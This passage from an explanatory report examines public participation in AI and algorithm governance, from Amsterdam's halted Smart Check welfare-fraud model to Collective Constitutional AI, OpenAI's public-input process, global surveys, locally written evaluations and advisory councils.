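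More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore greatly overestimated how many people should be investigated. A higher threshold would have been an easy way to reduce the number of flags, but it would not necessarily have removed the differences between groups.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model did not discriminate. Project manager Paul de Koning had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The elected city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. If the projected savings had been real, they would have covered these costs in about three months, so the financial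 risk was reasonable.

### What the claimants advised

The Participation Council consisted of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The city presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, about two years after design began, and answered questions at two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that using age and some other variables as risk factors was discriminatory, that the city was using personal data without enough transparency or democratic control, and that the whole method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

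According to the city's figures, caseworkers flag about 70 of every 1,000 applicants, and more than half of those flagged have done nothing wrong. A perfect system could therefore spare at least 35 people a needless investigation, but it would have to score all 1,000. The city thought this worthwhile to protect those 35 and people who might otherwise fall into debt, while the council thought it an intrusion on everyone else.

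The council's advice did not bind the city. The designers removed age and some other variables but did not accept the main recommendation. De Koning later said that the council would never have supported the project, because there was "too much emotion" in the group after earlier scandals. The elected city councillors had even less influence at this stage, because they learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot.

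### Whether the advice would have prevented the failure

If the city had followed the council's advice, the project would have ended 20 months earlier. The city would have saved part of the money, and nobody in the pilot would have been investigated because of the model. The needless investigations that the advice could have prevented were probably few, since the pilot lasted only a few months, and the harm was far smaller than in the childcare scandal.

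The council had warned that the system might discriminate, and the city stopped it because it could not rule that out. But published accounts of the council's advice mention no warning about women or Dutch nationals, whom the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. The city had also already removed age and other variables in response to the council's objections. The case would better support the claim that having a say in decisions prevents harm if the council had warned of the exact defect. It is still stronger evidence than most, because the claimants raised their concern before the city's first bias test, in May 2022, and it matched the eventual reason for stopping.

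Ending the pilot did not remove bias, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the return to the old method "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said the claimants had always said that the existing system was discriminatory.

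Claimants also had other priorities. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in a person's circumstances, and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed Smart Check, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. The council had a say on a system the city had already chosen, but not on which problem software should solve.

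### Contesting a score

In January 2024 Amsterdam abolished its Participation Council after an evaluation found that it did not function properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. A successor followed a year later. Under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the city must expressly weigh the new council's advice if it arrives on time, but need not follow it. Members of the old council can't join, because the city wants to give other people a turn. An amendment guarantees claimants or their organisations at least six of up to twelve seats (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*, 2025). This gives them a stronger place than consumer groups have on Europe's AI standards committee.

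The new council may not advise on individual cases. Claimants must use the ordinary complaint, objection and appeal procedures to challenge a decision, and these can work. Albine Grumböck, a single mother, went to court and won after a welfare office cut her benefits in 1984. A neighbour who worked at the office had secretly recorded visits from a male friend.

A risk score is harder to challenge than a decision about benefits, because it only determines whom officials investigate. If the investigation finds nothing, the benefit stays the same and the claimant has little to appeal against, even after a home visit or a delayed payment. One mother in Rotterdam complained after investigators went through her laundry and questioned her about intimate matters in front of her children. An official review upheld her complaint, which was about the investigators, not the score.

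Claimants also need to know that a score exists. Auditors found in 2021 that people in Rotterdam couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to the Pulitzer Center. Amsterdam explained how Smart Check worked in a public register, but a general description doesn't tell applicants the result for their own application. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives the example of a person who once had too much money to qualify for welfare but no longer does. If the city hasn't updated its records, the algorithm will use the old figure, and the applicant can only correct the mistake if someone tells them which figure it used.

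## Experiments in letting the public shape AI models and safety tests

Amsterdam's claimants could only advise the city to stop Smart Check. Some AI developers and non-profits have gone further and let members of the public write principles for a model or questions for a safety test. One of these projects also made it possible to compare a model that the public helped to shape with an otherwise identical one that it didn't, a comparison that case studies rarely allow.

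Having a say can mean very different things. In a consultation, an organisation asks for people's views and then decides for itself. People can also shape a test by choosing its questions or judging the answers, which affects what a developer learns about its system, though the developer may ignore the results. People with a veto can block a change or a release.

### Why representation might matter

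The case for representation rests on local knowledge, fairness and legitimacy. The argument from local knowledge is that people who suffer a harm are well placed to recognise it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites research supporting this claim. Researchers can test it by checking whether affected people find failures that others missed, and whether a model improves after a developer acts on their advice.

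According to the fairness argument, people who bear the consequences of a decision should have a part in it even if the result is no better, so test scores can't confirm or refute the argument. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, using a procedure that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage.

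Legitimacy concerns whether people have good reason to accept someone's authority to make the rules. A company might write excellent rules and still lack legitimacy. Evidence on legitimacy would include whether people who lost a vote accept the outcome, and whether they have a way to change it later. The results measured so far are mostly about local knowledge.

### A constitution from about 1,000 Americans

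The best experiment is from 2023, when Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco non-profit. The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution, and an AI model uses them to choose between possible answers. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers more like the chosen ones.

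Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative of the country in age, gender, income and region. Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also dropped some ideas that training can't implement, such as a demand that the chatbot report illegal activity.

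The researchers then turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution. They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution. Everything else was the same, including the data and the number of training steps, so any difference between the two models should come from the principles.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
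| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness score from human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The two models were equally capable, but the public's model was less biased. The bias test uses questions whose answers aren't in the accompanying text, such as which of two people stole a wallet, to check whether the model relies on a stereotype. The largest reduction was in bias about disability. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but only the public's had a principle on being accessible and adaptable to disabled people, which may explain the result.

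Anthropic's constitution did better on harmlessness, by a margin just large enough to be statistically significant. On this scale, a 22-point lead means that raters would prefer the leading model in about 53 of 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues treat the higher score as better in their discussion, but they label the row "harmfulness" in their table, which would reverse the result.

When the researchers asked both models whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other refused to answer. But the public's model declined more political questions, probably because participants had asked for impartiality. Its answers to opinion surveys therefore matched Americans' answers slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group.

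This is good evidence that changing the principles changes a model, but weaker evidence that representation does, because Anthropic's staff could have written the principle about disabled people themselves. A stronger experiment would include a third constitution, written by staff or disability experts told to reduce bias. The sample also didn't guarantee a particular share of disabled participants, so the result can't show that people affected by this bias corrected it.

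Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on the method, states that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows a specific principle. It cites an earlier study that found specific principles steer detailed behaviour better than general ones, which fits the result on disability.

### Majority rule and the protection of minorities

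The author of a 2026 article on law and AI training, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), objects that the collective process involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. Huang and colleagues had tried to prevent this. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of voting, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then received a score:

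group-aware consensus = share of larger group that agrees × share of smaller group that agrees

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a statement effectively needed at least 0.723 to enter the constitution. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agreed with a statement, about three-quarters of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.38. The smaller group could therefore keep out a principle that most of its members disliked.

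This protects people who vote alike on many questions, but not necessarily an ethnic or disabled minority whose members are spread across both groups. If 14% of each group rejected a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and pass. About one in eight Americans is Black, so a principle that every Black participant rejected could in theory have entered the constitution. The researchers couldn't have checked for this, because the survey company's tools didn't let them track race.

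One remedy is to record such characteristics and calculate support separately for each minority. A group that makes up 1% of adults would have only about ten members in a sample of this size, so the researchers would also need to recruit extra people from it.

There was little conflict in the actual vote, and for a typical statement one side led by about 75 percentage points. But people agree more easily on broad principles than on what to do when principles clash. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, so a minority can get a principle into the constitution and still lose whenever it conflicts with another one.

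### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that the company was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as India, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own languages.

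OpenAI picked prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 of them, without reading the Model Spec. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI concedes that this model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The 80% may therefore overstate how well the document itself matches public opinion.

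Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had an AI model propose some changes and a researcher propose others after reading the responses. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent.

According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, one adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains this wording. In its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI credits the same process with several other improvements from September 2025 but does not list them.

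OpenAI declined two larger requests from participants. Many wanted models to write political messages tailored to particular people, and a large share wanted erotica for consenting adults. The October 2025 version still barred tailored political persuasion and restricted erotica, though the company said it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings.

These participants mostly wanted looser rules, so giving people more say doesn't always give them more protection. A tailored message might exploit the fears of an ethnic group that might make up a small part of the panel. OpenAI's refusal may have protected that group better than the panel's preference would have. The company also notes that participants judged each answer in isolation, without weighing large-scale political manipulation or child safety.

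People might decide differently when they have time to hear the arguments. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, where they received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups, according to Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute. This method, called Deliberative Polling, is slower than having people rank answers but is closer to how a jury works.

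OpenAI reported changes to the text of the Spec but not how they affected its models' answers, and it didn't test its final proposals with the participants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which the company is investing.

### Surveys in 70 countries

The Collective Intelligence Project has surveyed far more countries than Anthropic or OpenAI did. It launched its Global Dialogues at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports the year's results, covering seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants answer questions and are asked for their reasons through an online tool that uses AI to support deliberation. *Democracy and AI*, the organization's review of the same year, gives six dialogues and over 10,000 participants. The lower total is more plausible,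 since one round had about 1,000 people.

In the Index, 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. This suggests that AI companies have a legitimacy problem, though it doesn't show that consulting the public would solve it.

The Index's claim that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives should be treated with caution, because trusting a chatbot's answers is very different from wanting it to govern. *Democracy and AI* gives 58% as the share who think AI could make better decisions for them than local representatives. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, only 37% agreed with a similar statement about government representatives.

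The sample also seems to contain unusually heavy users of AI. Two-thirds of participants used AI for emotional support at least monthly, while a far smaller share of internet users, even in rich countries, had adopted ChatGPT for any purpose by April 2025. Rapid growth in use that year and the availability of other chatbots can hardly explain such a large difference. People who are offline, or who encounter AI only when officials use it to make decisions about them, are probably missing.

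Even a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 people worldwide would tell researchers little about small groups. Roughly one person in a thousand speaks Tigrinya, so the sample would include about one Tigrinya speaker. Surveys can establish, as these did, that people in many countries want explanations and a way to challenge AI decisions, but they can't reveal a dangerous mistranslation in Tigrinya.

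The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used its findings to question their assumptions and plan their evaluations. It names no decision that changed as a result. It lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its partners and Google's charitable arm among its funders, so its claims of influence on the industry would benefit from outside confirmation.

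Conventional polls suggest that a worldwide vote wouldn't simply favour caution. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Nigeria had the highest net share of people who expected AI to improve society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, while respondents in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, found a similar pattern in a Gallup survey, with more optimism than concern across 37 countries and high levels of worry in Western ones. This fits the priority governments gave to capacity-building in Geneva. Optimism may also reflect how little people know about AI's failures in their own languages.

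### Tests with local questions

Local communities can contribute more to a test when they write its questions. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project launched Samiksha, a set of tests for India, with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people across India for small data tasks. Samiksha has more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages on health, farming, education and law. Karya's workers wrote queries and rated models' answers for accuracy, safety, usefulness, clarity and local relevance, with experts overseeing the work. They produced more than 100,000 ratings, about four for each query. By comparison, one native speaker annotated the Telugu answers in the government institutes' joint test.

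The workers had a say, but only within the four subjects the organisers chose. This still goes further than IndicSafe, where a team of regional experts wrote the prompts. The Collective Intelligence Project doesn't say who owns the queries, or whether the workers can object to how companies use them. Its review also gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell from it what Samiksha found that a translated test would have missed.

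A smaller project in Sri Lanka comes closer to an answer. Before the country's 2025 local elections, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with a local group called Factum and other civil society organisations to test chatbots on voters' practical questions. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the testers supplied the local context. A test translated from American English might check a chatbot's accuracy on American elections but miss that it was useless to a voter in Colombo. The result supports the argument from local knowledge, but it doesn't show that any voter was misled, and the review doesn't give the number of questions or models tested.

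In another Indian project, the organisation SimPPL tested models on reproductive and maternal health in three languages, using questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed. A good test probably needs both doctors and patients, because doctors may notice a dangerous dosage that patients would miss, while patients know which words they use for a symptom and which advice they can't afford to follow.

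Ordinary people can also decide what counts as a correct answer. In the United States, the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives what makes an AI system politically biased. This produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, and more than 70% of participants agreed across political groups. A company's staff could have written such a test much faster, but many liberals or conservatives would have had reason to distrust it. Public participation may therefore do more here to make the test legitimate than to add knowledge.

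Researchers could measure the value of local questions by running a translated test and a locally written one on the same models, then checking which failures also occur in real conversations. If the local test found more of these real failures, and users met fewer failures after the developer fixed those, the case for using local knowledge would be much stronger.

### Advisory councils at Google and in Africa

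Some organisations rely on a few experts to speak for affected groups. Google's Equitable AI Research Roundtable has met since 2019. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a coalition of outside experts in fields such as education, law, disability studies, health and criminal justice. At monthly meetings, Google's product teams explain how a product works and which failures they already know about. The experts point out other possible harms and suggest ways to reduce them. Their advice can lead to new test data, clearer controls for users or a different approach to fairness.

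Because members meet repeatedly, they can learn how the company works and ask what happened to their earlier advice, which a survey doesn't allow. But they have no veto, and the roundtable isn't a formal part of Google's AI governance. Smith-Loud and colleagues, who include Google staff and outside members, describe their own experience of the meetings, so their paper can't isolate the roundtable's effect on any product. The outside co-authors all work at American organisations, and their expertise may help Black or disabled Americans but offers little help with Kiswahili.

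The Africa Public Interest AI Council launched in October 2026. The Samawati Collective founded it with support from the Open Society Foundations, a large philanthropic funder, according to The Standard. Its six members work in journalism, AI governance, language technology, data and digital finance. Capital FM reports that the council will meet quarterly for an initial two years, commission research, hold public discussions and advise governments. It will not regulate companies or run AI projects.

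Maurice Otieno, who leads the Samawati Collective, says he wanted a small group who could say in public what others can't or won't. Such a group can speak more freely than a government delegation in Geneva, but the council's six members are unelected professionals and can't represent a continent. The council's public discussions will therefore matter a good deal, because they could include people who would never sit on it. The council is too new to have had a measurable effect.

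### Offline people and unpaid work

Recruiting participants online leaves out people whom AI can still harm. Anthropic's experiment also excluded people who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. The filter made the answers better informed, but it excluded many people who might later encounter such a system at a benefits office or in a hospital.

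Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers working with communities new to AI should spend more time explaining it and adapt the process to local languages and customs. Researchers could also hold meetings in person. These measures raise the cost per participant, so a project with a fixed budget would include fewer people. That tradeoff is reasonable if the aim is to discover unknown harms, since a few well-informed conversations may reveal more than another thousand online votes.

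Participation also takes time, and the people with the most reason to take part often have the least time to spare. Payment can solve much of this problem. Google pays the members of its roundtable, and Samiksha pays its workers for each task. Anthropic paid the raters who compared its models at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. At that rate, paying 1,000 people for half an hour would cost $7,750, which a large AI company can afford. But payment gives the funder some influence, and a council that depends on one company may hesitate to criticise it.

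### Consultation without power

The most serious objection is that consultation can make a decision look democratic when the same people still make it. A company may cite a public survey in its defence even though it chose the questions and could ignore the answers. None of these projects gave participants a veto.

| Project | Participants | What they contributed | Who decided what to do with it |
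|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Principles and votes | Researchers, using a scoring formula |
| OpenAI's public input | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings and reasons | OpenAI |
| Global Dialogues | More than 6,000 people in 70 countries | Opinions | Companies and governments |
| Samiksha | Paid workers across India | Test questions and ratings | Developers and governments |
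| Google's roundtable | Outside experts | Advice on products | Google |
| Africa Public Interest AI Council | Six members | Research and public advice | Governments and other institutions |

Participants had the most influence in Collective Constitutional AI, because the researchers had committed to turning the best-supported statements into training principles. OpenAI reviewed its proposals internally and warned that changes to its highest-level rules were less likely. The company acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts hard to interpret.

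Publishing the evidence partly answers the charge of tokenism. Huang and colleagues released their participants' anonymised votes, and OpenAI released its dataset and described proposals it had turned down. Outsiders can compare what participants asked for with the outcome, which the public couldn't do when British police chiefs lowered their face search threshold. A company could go further by explaining in writing why it rejected each proposal and asking participants whether the explanation satisfied them.

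A general veto would also have drawbacks. If 20 groups could each block any change to a chatbot, and each objected to one change in 20 independently of the others, about 64% of changes would draw at least one veto, including many that would make the chatbot safer for the other groups.

A narrower power, such as control over a community's own data, might work better. Charlette N'Guessan, a member of the African council, complains that Africa is mostly a source of data, and argues that ownership of that data will determine whether Africa takes part in the AI economy or only supplies its data. If Hausa speakers owned a set of test questions, they could require any company that used them to publish the results or fix the worst failures before release. But a company that disliked those terms could still release its chatbot without testing it in Hausa, unless a regulator or a large customer insisted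 on the test.
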